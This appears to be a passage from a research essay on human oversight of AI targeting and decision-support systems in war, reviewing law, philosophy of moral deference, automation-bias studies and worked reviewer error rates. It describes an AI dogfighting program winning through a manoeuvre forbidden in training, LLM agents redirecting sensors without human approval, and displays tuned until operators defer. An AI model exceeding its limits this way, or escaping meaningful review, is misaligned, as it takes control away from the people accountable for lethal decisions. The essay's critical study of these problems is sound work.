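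Finally, the display reduces the remaining doubt to a single number. If 87 per cent is a true probability, the designer could equally have written that about one such building in eight is something else. The number also doesn't show whether the doubt comes from a blurred picture, which another drone pass might settle, or from two sources that contradict each other. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US defence institute in Hawaii, warns that confidence scores and layers of validation can work as a "moral car wash", after which leaders experience violence as technically authorised and no longer as their own.

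### Displaying information and generating targets

Nobody can watch four weeks of video in two minutes, so some selection is unavoidable, but it is hard to say which kinds of selection take the decision away from the officer. Villar (2026), in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, proposes drawing the line between systems that display information and systems that generate target profiles. The title refers to the AI company's refusal, in February 2026, to let its models be used in fully autonomous weapons. Villar thinks this refusal, whatever its merits, suggests that having a human authorise the attack is a sufficient safeguard.

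Villar starts from the legal rule that a civilian who takes a direct part in fighting loses protection only while he does so. An officer must therefore look at what the person is doing now and in what circumstances. Software that only presents what sensors have gathered leaves the officer free to do that, but profiling software correlates data points, picks out people or objects that share certain features, and presents them ready for attack. Villar calls the product "weaponized data". In her view, the data have lost the context that gave them meaning, so an approval based on them is not a legal assessment at all.

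Villar's test draws the line in roughly the right place, but there are awkward cases on both sides. A system might nominate no targets and only show the officer a map of every transmitter, armed man and military vehicle from the past week. The map omits the school because nobody connected the school's records to the system. She picks the target herself, so her judgment is intact by Villar's test, yet almost anyone with that map would have picked the same building. Another system might nominate a single tank in an open field and attach the full video, the time of each picture and a note that two sensors disagree. This is a target profile, but she can judge it perfectly well.

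Villar could reply that real headquarters do not attach the full video. That may be so, but then the damage comes from missing evidence and too little time, and a headquarters could provide the evidence and allow more time without giving up nominations.

A machine's nomination of a target can change an officer's decision even when nothing is hidden from her. If she were choosing targets from a map, she would need a reason to attack. Once the machine has nominated a target, the strike goes ahead unless she finds a reason to stop it. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite contrary evidence, would make this difference larger.

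### Facts from the machine, values from the human

Another proposal is to have the machine supply the facts and leave value judgments to the human. For example, the software may report that three people live next door, but only the officer may decide whether killing them would be justified.

Bode connects this kind of thinking to a habit in systems engineering of listing what humans and machines are each better at. A 2018 British defence paper uses the same principle to choose which tasks to automate. Critics of the lists object that handing one task to a machine changes the others. For example, people who now monitor a job they used to do find it hard to stay alert.

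Proportionality is a good test of the proposal because the rule seems to combine a factual question, how much harm to civilians is expected, with a moral one, whether that harm is excessive. Armed forces already use software for the factual question, in what they call collateral damage estimation.

The estimate itself is full of value judgments. Suppose the display shows three expected civilian deaths. Whoever designed the estimate had to decide who counts as a civilian, including whether a neighbour who sometimes carries messages for the fighters is one at the moment of attack. They had to decide whether to count only people killed by the blast or also those who fall ill after it breaks the water main. They also reduced a range of possible outcomes to one number. Three expected deaths can mean that three people will almost certainly die, or that there is a one in ten chance of killing thirty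 people in a shelter. A commander might accept one of these risks and refuse the other.

In 2023 the legal scholar Taylor Woodcock described proportionality as a standard, in contrast to a rule such as a speed limit, which anyone with the right instrument can apply. Applying a standard requires discretion. The legal test is what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information reasonably available before the attack, and what is reasonable depends on training, experience and an understanding that commanders share.

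Woodcock concludes that software that recommends an attack as proportionate is unfit for that purpose. The law requires a judgment about the particular case by someone who can appreciate what a human life is worth, whereas the software's output reflects how well the case fits patterns in past data. Software that only supplies information is less objectionable, but it can still steer the reasoning, because selecting what is relevant about the civilians in an area is itself a contextual judgment.

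Woodcock's objection that software cannot handle context at all is now harder to maintain. Woodcock had in mind models that match new cases to statistical patterns, whereas a current language model can discuss a description of the street, the campaign and the commander's aims, though it may do this badly. The claim about who must do the reasoning does not depend on how good the output is. If the law requires a commander to form a judgment, a correct answer from a machine does not meet that requirement by itself.

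The division of labour, in which the machine supplies facts and the human supplies values, might survive in a modest form. A program could count the people in a street, provided that commanders choose what it counts and the officer using it knows what they chose. If it then estimated three deaths, she could ask whether that was an average based on a one in ten chance of thirty. It would be a mistake for her to treat the estimate as a plain fact, as if it involved no value judgements.

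### Taking a moral verdict on trust

If a system's verdicts on proportionality were right more often than the officer's, it is not obvious what would be wrong with accepting them. Philosophers call the general problem moral deference.

Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, compares two phone apps. Nobody minds if he relies on Google Maps to find a restaurant. Yet something seems wrong with relying on an imaginary Google Morals to find out whether he may eat meat, even if its answers are true. Howell does not think that all deference is equally troubling:

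- Someone may accept a moral view because a scientist knows more about the facts, such as whether an animal can suffer. This seems harmless in most cases.
- Someone may ask a priest to apply values that they both hold. The priest then serves as a "moral calculator", which is somewhat troubling, and more so if the person does not know which values he is using.
- Someone may adopt an entirely new value because the priest says so. Howell finds this the worst case.

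A proportionality program would only be applying the officer's own values if commanders had published its weights and she agreed with them. But if the weights came from training and nobody can state them, she cannot tell whose values she is applying.

In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) explains the unease by separating moral knowledge from moral understanding. A person can know that an act is wrong because a reliable friend told her. To understand why it is wrong, she must be able to follow and give an explanation, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in a similar case with different details. People acquire these abilities through practice and seldom through testimony.

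Understanding helps with the next case, but Hills thinks it also affects the moral worth of the act. Kant described a shopkeeper who gives correct change out of self-interest, so his act has no moral worth. On Hills's view, the act of a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him it was right also falls short of moral worth, though his motives may be good. In *Skepticism about Pure Moral Deference*, McGrath (2026) defends a similar explanation, which she first gave in 2011, that a person who simply defers cannot do the right thing for the reasons that make it right.

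If an analyst tells the officer that nine people live next door, not three, she can work out whether the strike is still acceptable, provided she understood why it was acceptable before. If she just trusted the verdict, she has to run the program again.

Enoch (2014) makes a strong case for the other side in *A Defense of Moral Deference*. He argues that, other things equal, people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, so deferring to an expert who is more likely to be right can be permissible, admirable or even obligatory. The neighbours bear the risk of the officer being wrong, and it would be odd to tell them that she exposed them to it for the sake of her moral understanding. Hills concedes that people whose judgment is poor or biased should sometimes do as they are told, even though a fully virtuous person would rarely need to.

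Others doubt there is much to explain. According to Hills, Paulina Sliwa thinks the usual examples mislead because they involve either people ignorant of basic morality or questions so disputed that no adviser could be reliable. McGrath is also responding to Williamson, who in 2025 dismissed the unease as a parochial preference for autonomy.

Enoch's argument works best where we can tell who the expert is. Engineers can test vehicle-detection software by checking whether a vehicle was there, but no such check can establish whether three deaths were excessive. Howell points out that an adviser can earn trust on moral questions we can judge and then deserve it on others. That seems right about people, but a model that does well on familiar cases may fail on unfamiliar ones, where the officer most needs help.

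Even if she is right to defer, she has judged only that the system is reliable, whereas under the tool model she is supposed to have judged that this command post is worth these lives.

If a program also gave its reasons, she could assess them, and Hills has no objection to advice that people assess critically. But it is doubtful that people do this with AI. Landes, Francis and Everett, in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found that a language model's moral recommendations were no more persuasive with good reasons than with none, though plainly absurd reasons may have made them less persuasive. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports a similar result. The participants in these experiments were not officers deciding on strikes, but the findings count against assuming that people will assess advice rather than defer to it once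 it comes with an explanation.

### Agency spread between people and machines

Bode thinks the officer's part of a decision cannot be separated from the software's as neatly as we have assumed so far. She understands agency as the capacity to decide and act, and argues that when people work with AI it becomes "distributed agency", which arises from the interaction and belongs to neither side alone. She and Nadibaidze had already introduced the idea in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Military Domain and the Responsible AI Framework* (2024), on the law blog Opinio Juris.

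Bode places working practices on a spectrum, from those that leave more room for human judgment to those that leave more to the machine. Too much data, too little time and the ambition to fight at machine speed push practices towards the machine end. She argues that if a practice goes far enough in that direction, the people who use force lose some or all of their moral agency. At a UN meeting in Geneva, Bode (2026) described human control in such cases as "nominal", even if a human has the final say over targets.

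This view draws on a sociological theory in which an "actant" is anything that takes part in a process. A speed bump and the map that omits a village are both actants, so distributed agency does not by itself move any moral responsibility to the software.

Bode more usefully observes that programmers and the workers who label training data also make choices that express values. Another human, such as the engineer who set the cut-off, has therefore already decided much of what the officer no longer can. This supports the claim that humans remain the agents of the strike, but not that the officer does. If the model learned a feature that nobody picked, even this weaker claim needs other support, such as a decision to accept the model by the people who tested it.

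### Staffs have always filtered

Defenders of the tool model can reply that human staffs have always chosen what commanders see, so if this selection destroys agency, generals lost theirs long before computers. Clerks left most reports off a general's map, sometimes because a report came late and sometimes because they thought he would not like it.

An example from Davidovic (2026), *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, helps with this reply, though she uses it for another purpose. A police officer tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun. The officer doesn't mention that video supports the suspect's alibi, and the prosecutor charges an innocent man. She signed the papers, but she made the mistake mainly because the officer left out the video.

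People who filter information can also leave the decision-maker with little to decide, but their judgment still explains the outcome. If a police officer omits an alibi, an inquiry can ask him why and learn whether he was malicious, lazy or honestly mistaken. If a model omits the alibi because it ranked low, there may be nobody whose judgment explains the omission.

Before deciding, a commander can ask an intelligence officer what he left out. The officer can search his memory, including things he never wrote down, guess from the question what worries her, and call his source again. A program that scores images gives her the same score however she phrases the question. A language model will generate a fluent answer, but it may be a plausible story rather than a record of what produced the ranking. Human colleagues also invent reasons after the fact, so the difference is one of degree.

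Human analysts have different blind spots, so one may notice what another missed. A second headquarters running the same software on the same data does not provide that check, because copies of a model share the same blind spots.

### Language-model agents that fuse the data

Davidovic is mainly concerned with a newer kind of filter, the agent built on a large language model. "Agent" here is an engineering term for software that breaks a goal into steps, uses other tools to carry them out, checks the results and tries again. She considers the use of these agents for data fusion, which combines reports from many sensors and sources into one picture.

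The defence company Anduril already sells a platform called Lattice for this purpose. Davidovic finds no public evidence that it has language-model agents at its core, but she expects armed forces to adopt them. The US military's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents in work ranging "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Research on related tools includes *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (Dantas, 2026), which draws on a data-fusion project that the Brazilian Air Force funds.

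In one of Davidovic's examples, a commander says in plain language that there may be a hostage in one of several trucks and asks which one. The agent compares the feeds, finds that three cameras picked up a little blue that matches the hostage's clothes, and gives a probable answer. If the evidence is thin, it can direct another sensor at the trucks without asking anyone. It also keeps a memory, so if tree shade once changed the apparent colour of an enemy vehicle, it may proceed on lower confidence the next time it detects that type of vehicle under trees.

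Earlier systems stopped for human input at points that engineers had fixed beforehand. With an agent, those points depend on how the model interprets the situation. Even if engineers require it to consult a human when in doubt, the model's output determines what counts as doubt. A human chose the cut-off for the town of 5,000 buildings, but with an agent the cut-off could vary from street to street without anyone choosing it.

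Davidovic proposes a minimum standard, that human judgment must be a key part of the explanation and the justification of what happened. Data fusion does much to determine why one target is struck and another is not, so she concludes that language-model agents in this role fail the standard. She considers three objections:

- Humans exercise judgment when they build and test the agent. She replies that it then reinterprets their aims so often that those aims no longer explain a particular strike.
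- Humans could monitor the agent as it works. She replies that it processes too much for them to follow, so they would need other AI tools, which would also have to interpret what they see.
- A human still makes the final decision. She replies with the prosecutor, who reasoned properly from what she had.

She thinks a ban would be unrealistic and wants governments to rely less on human sign-off and more on testing and on controls that no language model interprets.

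Her conclusion is probably too strong as a general claim. She argues from how such agents work and from imagined cases, and human judgment can explain more or less of an outcome. The commander's question about the hostage, for example, explains much of what the agent did next. Her own remedy would also restore some human judgment if it worked. Engineers could use ordinary code to require that every report of civilians near a target reach the officer unaltered. But when the report is a line in a patrol's notes or a few seconds of drone video, a model would probably still have to recognise that it is about civilians.

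## Whether the human can check the advice

Even with a working reject button, the officer can deliberately overrule a bad nomination only if she can tell that it is bad. To tell, she needs evidence that does not come from the machine, the skill to judge it, and enough time. None of these is much use alone. An analyst with twenty years' experience and an hour to spare can do little to check a nomination if all she has is the page the software produced.

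### Why rereading the display adds little

Suppose the software marks a building as a command post because a blurred picture seems to show aerials on the roof. The officer looks at the same picture, with the software's box around the aerials, and sees aerials too. If the model is wrong, whatever caused its error is likely to mislead her as well, so her agreement is weak evidence that it is right. To find out whether the aerials are really washing poles, she needs a sharper picture or a report from somebody who has walked down the street.

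Hospitals face this problem when they require two nurses to check a drug before giving it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies of the practice. They cite observations in which nurses carried out over 90 per cent of the required checks, but only about 1 per cent of the checks were fully independent. In an independent check, the second nurse compares the prepared dose with the original order before looking at her colleague's result. In most of the observed checks, something the first nurse said or did influenced the second, and these "primed" checks did not significantly reduce errors.

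Two people can also check a step and miss the mistake in it. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 drug errors that reached the simulated patient although a second check could still have caught them. In 14 of these cases, the nurses had checked the incorrect step and let it through. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, which draws on observation of children's wards, describes primed checks as "performative at best". One nurse saw no reason to repeat the whole process for a dose that had not changed in three shifts, because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". That reasoning is understandable for a familiar pill but riskier for a building, because a family could have moved in since the last check.

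Records of checks show little about their quality. One American rehabilitation facility in the review by Zhao and colleagues introduced stickers for the second nurse to sign, and the share of insulin doses with a documented check rose from 35 to 72 per cent. The stickers show that more nurses signed, but not whether they worked out the dose themselves. Similarly, a headquarters that logs every approval cannot tell from the log how well the advice was checked.

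The officer's task is harder than the nurse's in one respect. A nurse can compare the syringe with a written order, but nobody has a written record of who is in the building, so an independent check usually means collecting new evidence. It is also uncertain how much independent checks help in hospitals, because few studies have separated them from primed ones. In one encouraging case, a children's hospital built a two-person check of infusion pumps into its routine, raised compliance from zero to 90 per cent, and caught four programming errors without noticeable delays.

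An officer's skill can make her judgement partly independent of the model's even when both rely on the same data. If she has lived in the region, she may recognise a wedding tent where the model found a vehicle shelter. She also needs to know when the software is unreliable, for example at dusk. But she has to be willing to use what she knows. Zhao and colleagues report that junior nurses sometimes avoid asking senior ones for a check, for fear of seeming to question their expertise, and a lieutenant may be similarly reluctant to question a system that her generals have praised.

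### The white van

Michael Santoro, a management professor, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that an operator who has no more information than the system cannot reliably overrule its individual decisions, and should watch for signs that the system as a whole is failing. In one example, soldiers have a report that links a threat to a white van, and a white van appears. They have to judge it by context, such as how it moves and whether that is unusual for the area. Santoro argues that if such cues are regular enough to guide a human, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If the soldiers are instead relying on intuition formed under stress, he does not think lives should depend on it. He also doubts that humans have an advantage in novel situations, since a situation too strange for a model built on extensive data will probably be too strange for one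 tired operator.

He is probably right about an operator who has no more information than the system. But this model may lack a cue that engineers could build into another. If the sergeant at a checkpoint knows that the baker's van comes through at six every morning, and the model does not, the sergeant has a good reason to object. A reviewer can also be useful without being better than the machine overall, as long as she catches some of its mistakes and doesn't reject too much of its good advice.

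### A thousand nominations

In an invented example, the software nominates 1,000 buildings, of which 900 are military targets and 100 are not. One reviewer, Lena, has drone video that the software has not processed and can telephone a patrol. She rejects 40 per cent of the non-military buildings and, because she is sometimes too cautious, 5 per cent of the military targets. Another reviewer, Marek, sees only the page the software produces. He rejects 10 per cent of the non-military buildings and 2 per cent of the military targets.

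| | No review | Marek (machine's page only) | Lena (her own evidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong nominations rejected | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| Right nominations rejected | 0 | 18 | 45 |
| Strikes approved | 1,000 | 972 | 915 |
| Errors among approved strikes | 100 (10%) | 90 (9.3%) | 60 (6.6%) |

Lena misses most of the machine's errors, but because of her the army attacks 40 fewer buildings by mistake. Marek changes very little, although he has also stopped 28 strikes.

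A reviewer who rejected one nomination in ten at random would stop about 100 strikes, more than Lena does, but about 10 per cent of the remaining strikes would still be errors. So an army cannot show that its officers are checking the software's nominations just by reporting how often they overrule it. It would have to show that they reject wrong nominations much more often than right ones.

Commanders may also want to know how often an override is correct. Let *a* be the share of the machine's nominations that are right, *c* the share of wrong nominations that the reviewer rejects, and *f* the share of right nominations that she rejects. Then:

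Share of overrides that are correct = (1 − *a*)*c* / [(1 − *a*)*c* + *af*]

Lena is right in 40 of her 85 overrides, or 47 per cent. If engineers improve the software until 99 per cent of its nominations are right, and Lena stays as good as she was, then 100 of every 10,000 nominations are wrong. She rejects 40 of those, but she also rejects 495 of the 9,900 right ones, so only about 7.5 per cent of her overrides are now correct. A commander who looked at her record would see that more than nine in ten of her overrides were wrong, and he might well tell her to stop overriding the software.

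That could be a mistake. Lena gives up 495 real targets to prevent 40 wrongful strikes, or about 12 targets for each strike prevented. If every wrongful strike kills someone, her overrides are worth making when a wrongful killing is more than about 12 times as bad as a missed target. In general, this ratio is *af* / [(1 − *a*)*c*], which is about 1.1 when the software is 90 per cent accurate and about 125 when it is 99.9 per cent accurate.

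Whether a wrongful killing is 12 times as bad as a missed threat depends on the target. If a fuel truck gets away until tomorrow, the army may lose almost nothing. If a launcher is about to fire on a town, missing it may also kill a family. Santoro wants armed forces to decide beforehand, in doctrine and rules of engagement, how to weigh missed threats against civilian harm. Lena's commander would then at least know what to compare her record with.

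The calculation is probably too favourable to Lena, because it keeps the share of errors she catches at 40 per cent after the software improves. Better software would presumably stop making the obvious mistakes first, such as labelling a tractor as a launcher, and the remaining ones would be harder for her to spot too. If she caught only 20 per cent of them, she would give up about 25 targets for each wrongful strike she prevented.

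### Twenty seconds or ten minutes

A reviewer can read the address and the score and glance at a picture in 20 seconds. With ten minutes, she can bring up video from another sensor, ask an analyst what happened at the building last week, and call the patrol. Suppose Marek's results are typical of 20-second checks and Lena's of ten-minute checks. One person would need about five and a half hours to check 1,000 nominations at 20 seconds each, or 167 hours at ten minutes each. A cell of 20 people would need about 17 minutes or a little over eight hours.

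The quick look catches nearly two errors per hour of work, whereas the slow check takes about four hours to catch one. But the quick look leaves 90 wrongful strikes, compared with 60 for the slow check. The Army's hoped-for pace of 72 seconds per decision is much closer to Marek's 20-second look than to Lena's ten-minute check. The cell could save the ten-minute checks for doubtful cases, but someone would first have to recognise those cases in 20 seconds, and a wrong recommendation made with high confidence would not look doubtful.

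More time doesn't help if the reviewer has only the machine's page, because they would spend most of the ten minutes rereading it. Outside evidence may also be hardest to get when it matters most. In a fictional scene in Military Strategy Magazine, an officer named Rostova has to respond to a system called ARGUS when a strike could start a wider war. She wants a ground unit to confirm visually what is there, but jamming has cut off the whole sector. To judge the system's advice, she has little more than a colleague's remark that ARGUS was "almost always right during training".

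### Displays that engineers tune for agreement

The way engineers test the system may also deprive the reviewer of useful evidence. Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, points out that engineers test the software and its operators together, as they should. If the combination performs badly, they often change the display or the training until operators respond in the way the testers consider right.

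In Davidovic's example, an algorithm recognises legitimate targets better than people do, but the staff who test it distrust it when the target is beside something that looks like a school bus but isn't one, or when lights flash in a corner of the screen. Engineers remove the misleading information, and the staff then rightly rely on the algorithm more often. She doubts that people exercise meaningful control over a system that engineers have adjusted this way, even if they have enough time and an explanation of its output.

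The change reduces *f*, which is an improvement, but it may also reduce *c*, because the object beside the target may one day really be a school bus. The tests would reveal this loss only if they included enough cases in which the algorithm was wrong and the bus was real. Such cases would be rare with a very accurate algorithm, so engineers could turn a reviewer like Lena into one like Marek while every test result improved.

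### Unpredictable brilliance

*From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, points out that people can in principle check a model's factual claims, such as whether a building it nominates is a command post. Operators can in principle verify its identification of an enemy vehicle, and engineers can retrain the model if it is wrong. Advice on how to conduct an operation is different, because there may be nothing on the ground that settles whether it is good.

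Simpson's argument about such advice depends on a property he calls "unpredictable brilliance". He introduces it with AlphaGo's move 37, a Go move that experts first took for a blunder. He explains this property partly by how much these programs practise. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, played 4.9 million games against itself, so it could try moves that human players had long dismissed. AlphaGo also maximised its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. It would choose a 90 per cent chance of a narrow win over an 89 per cent chance of a large one. People like a big lead, partly because it is usually a sign that they are winning.

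Simpson expects the most valuable military advice to have the same character. A plan that any competent staff would have produced offers only a modest improvement, while the plans most likely to unbalance an enemy may look wasteful or dangerous to the commander who has to approve them. If she rejects such a plan, she can defend her decision by the accepted principles of her profession, but she may lose a decisive advantage. If she accepts it, she puts some of her soldiers at greater risk, possibly without their knowledge. Simpson therefore thinks she can judge the advice only by the system's general reliability.

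The last step does not follow, because a system may be reliable overall but unreliable on the plans that surprise people. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 950 of 1,000 plans are good and that 60 of the 1,000 would look like mistakes to any trained officer. If 20 of those 60 are brilliant and 40 are mistakes, then two thirds of the plans that look wrong to her are wrong, despite the system's 95 per cent record. Her surprise is evidence of a mistake, and she needs the system's record on surprising plans to know how much weight to give it.

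Such a record would be hard to compile. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games, each with a known winner. An army carries out a plan once, and nobody learns how the rejected alternative would have turned out, as Simpson acknowledges in a note. He also accepts that training with the system cannot remove the problem. The system's usefulness depends on predicting an enemy who is absent from exercises and changes his methods once the fighting starts.

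Advice can also be surprising because the designers left something out of the system's goal. In simulated dogfights that Simpson describes, a program beat its human opponent 5–0, relying heavily on flying straight at the other aircraft and firing. Human pilots avoid this manoeuvre because they might collide, and it is forbidden in training. It worked very well in the simulation, where nobody could die. A plan to fire rockets from behind a hospital might similarly surprise a commander, because her staff would have ruled it out from the start.

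### The alleged duty to comply

Simpson bases the duty to follow such advice on the commander's role, which is to achieve the campaign's objectives while minimising risk to her own personnel and to civilians. In his view, she may not accept a worse result for the sake of "softer" values, such as being able to explain a decision. Davidovic makes the related point that keeping a human in the loop for safety's sake is very hard to justify if the weapon system is safer without one.

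Simpson tests his conclusion against medicine. Some bioethicists object that diagnostic AI may weaken trust between doctor and patient, and may give patients less say in their own treatment, even if it gets better results. He accepts that this could justify limits on medical AI. But a patient who accepts a somewhat worse chance of recovery so that she can understand her treatment is risking her own life, while a commander who made the same choice would be risking other people's lives.

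Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes MAI-DxO, a system that asks questions and orders tests in simulated cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system found the expected diagnosis in 83 per cent of 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36 per cent with textbooks and online references and 22 per cent without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and physicians 47 per cent.

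A physician who overruled the system whenever they disagreed would score the same as she would without it. This is a strong argument against overruling such a system on instinct, but she could still check its diagnosis, for example by ordering a further test that would distinguish it from hers. The result would be evidence that neither of them had before. The benchmark did not include teams of specialists or measure what happened to patients. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital comparing the system's assessments with physicians' independent ones.

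Medical advice is also often easier to check than targeting advice. Each case in the benchmark has an expected diagnosis, so researchers can count how often the system is right. An army may never learn who was in a building it destroyed, and is even less likely to learn who was in one it spared. Simpson's duty applies only where the military knows that the advice leads to better results. It may well know this about advice on recognising tanks, but it is hard to see how it could know this about surprising plans against a new enemy before the war was well under way.

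The contrast between patients and soldiers also leaves out the people who live in the town. Soldiers in professional armies accepted a high level of risk when they joined, but the residents accepted none. Simpson himself holds that an army may not use autonomous weapons to make its soldiers safer by shifting risk to people who are not liable to be killed, and that using the weapons should reduce the risk to non-combatants. If the same limits apply to advice, as they presumably should, no commander has a duty to follow a plan that saves her soldiers by endangering the town. For the residents, an explanation is more than a "softer" value, because it may let an officer find the mistake that would have killed them.

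If the software is 99 per cent accurate and Marek performs as before, he gives up about 20 targets for each wrongful strike he prevents, so he should probably overrule it rarely. Lena gives up about 12, and would presumably give up fewer if she overruled it only when the patrol had told her something specific. These figures support a narrower duty, and a sensible rule might be to follow a well-tested system unless the officer has a legal objection or evidence that the system did not have. The army would then have a duty to give its officers a realistic chance of getting such evidence.

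### Checking for unlawfulness

A commander who cannot judge whether a plan is good may still be able to judge whether it is lawful. She may not know whether sending a tank into a town, as in Simpson's example, will succeed. But if the plan calls for the tank to shell an occupied school on the way, she can reject it without understanding the rest. Similarly, a patient who knows nothing about surgery can notice that the surgeon has marked the wrong knee. Nothing in Simpson's argument obliges the commander to follow unlawful advice.

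This works better for distinction than for proportionality. If the military gain depends on an idea she cannot follow, she does not know what to weigh the expected civilian deaths against. She could count only the gain she can see for herself and refuse if it does not justify those deaths, but she would then sometimes reject a plan that would have shortened the battle and saved soldiers. If she instead takes the gain on trust, the system's estimate of its own plan largely determines how many civilians she may kill for it. That is hard to reconcile with a legal test based on what a reasonable commander would have concluded.

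### What explanations add

People can assess some surprising advice once someone explains it. Simpson himself suggests why a system might send a tank where infantry would normally go. Its intelligence may show that there is almost certainly no enemy infantry in the town, but that the enemy is preparing positions on the far side that would block a crucial bridge. The tank would have the speed and firepower to dislodge them. Any officer can follow that reasoning, and she can ask whether anyone has seen infantry in the town. Go players also came to understand move 37, though none of them would have played it. Fan Hui, the European champion, said afterwards that it made all the earlier stones work together.

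Simpson worries that the system's assessments may remain hidden from the commander. If engineers can reveal them, much of his argument no longer applies, because she can judge the assessments themselves as well as the system's general record. His argument still has force when the advice rests on millions of simulated battles and nobody can put the reason for it into words.

An explanation of a score repeats evidence the score already includes. If the software lists the aerials, the night traffic and the intercepted calls behind its 87 per cent, an officer who becomes more confident just from reading the list is counting them twice. The list can still show her where to look. She can compare "aerials on the roof" with a sharper picture, but she has no way to check "high similarity to known command posts".

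An explanation can help an officer check the advice even if it does not reflect how the model reached its answer. A language model may invent a plausible reason for sending the tank, such as that the town is free of enemy infantry. If a patrol confirms this, the plan has some support regardless of where the claim came from. Omissions are more dangerous, because the officer can spend her whole ten minutes confirming the signs that the software lists and never notice the washing line that is not on the list. She might gain more from a short list of ways the nomination could be wrong, with a source that could settle each one. If she had only two minutes, she might have time to check one.

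## How often people overrule a machine that is wrong

The rates at which Lena and Marek rejected the software's wrong nominations, 40 per cent and 10 per cent, were invented. Psychologists have measured real rates since the 1990s, mostly among students and members of the public, and in the last few years among cadets and soldiers too. The newer results are in some respects less alarming than the older ones, but they don't cover the kind of mistake that matters most to the family in the basement.

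### Three kinds of mistake

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers of plants and aircraft automate a task because they think people are unreliable at it, and then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people are bad at watching something that rarely goes wrong, and operators who no longer do the job gradually lose the skill they need to take over.

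In the 1990s, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues tested whether people in simulated cockpits would catch a computer's mistakes. In one experiment, students monitored a simulated flight using gauges that were always right. Some also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed events it failed to announce, though students without it generally noticed them. Those with the aid also followed its instructions when the gauges contradicted it.

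Psychologists call the first mistake an error of omission and the second an error of commission, and automation bias covers both. An officer commits an error of commission if she approves a strike on a home because the software has marked it as a command post. She commits an error of omission if she overlooks the washing line because nothing on the display highlights it.

People can also rely on a machine too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

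### Random advice about whom to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran the experiments that critics of military AI have most reason to cite. Participants saw eight greyscale pictures for 650 milliseconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them, they answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded them that mistakes could kill children. The robot's answers were random, but participants were not told this.

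In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants reversed their answer in 58 per cent of the cases where the robot disagreed. In the second, with 423 people online, they did so in 67 per cent. They changed their minds about whether to kill roughly as often. When the robot disagreed, the online group's accuracy fell from 65 per cent to 41 per cent, which is below chance. If a person is right 65 per cent of the time, an adviser who contradicts her at random is wrong in 65 per cent of those cases, so deferring to it lowers her accuracy. The robot's appearance made little difference, as people reversed 68 per cent of their answers for an expressive humanoid and 65 per cent for a machine that only displayed text.

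These are high rates, but the participants had nothing to check the advice against. The symbol was gone, and nobody told them afterwards whether they or the robot had been right. Those who changed their answer had been only about 50 per cent confident in it, compared with about 66 per cent for those who kept theirs. Someone who is nearly guessing can reasonably follow an adviser she believes to be good, but the participants were wrong to believe this without evidence. The robot's introduction described it as fallible, yet participants in the second experiment rated its ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9.

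The experiments mainly show what people do when, like Marek, they have a machine's verdict and no independent evidence. Holbrook and colleagues point out that the task does not resemble real military procedures and that future studies should include people with relevant expertise.

### Aircraft at a glance

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look at the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail and decide whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. An AI or a human analyst then offered an identification, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep or change their answer.

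People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for those with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. The differences are modest, though, and the sample included few real experts, since only 25 people answered both knowledge questions correctly. And because people should change their answer when the advice is right, we can't tell from these figures which group relied on AI too much.

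In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, both groups had enough visual information to check the AI's advice. When the AI was wrong in these rounds, the civilians had an estimated 18 per cent chance of switching to its wrong answer, and the cadets had an 8 per cent chance. These rates understate the influence of bad advice, because people whose first answer was already wrong could not switch from a right answer to a wrong one.

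The cadets also paid more attention to evidence of reliability. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser that had "undergone extensive testing" as for one still in testing, while the young civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues suggest West Point's training may be responsible, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were better at the task to begin with, scoring 77 per cent in the practice rounds. The civilians scored 52 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The difference in susceptibility remained after statistical adjustment for practice scores. But the civilians had taken the test three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI.

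Kahn and colleagues also report that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias, at about 45 per cent of trials in both groups. This figure is hard to interpret because the number of trials they count is close to the number of all the easier rounds with AI advice. It therefore seems to include people who were right from the start, received advice that agreed with them, and kept their answer, which would not be aversion.

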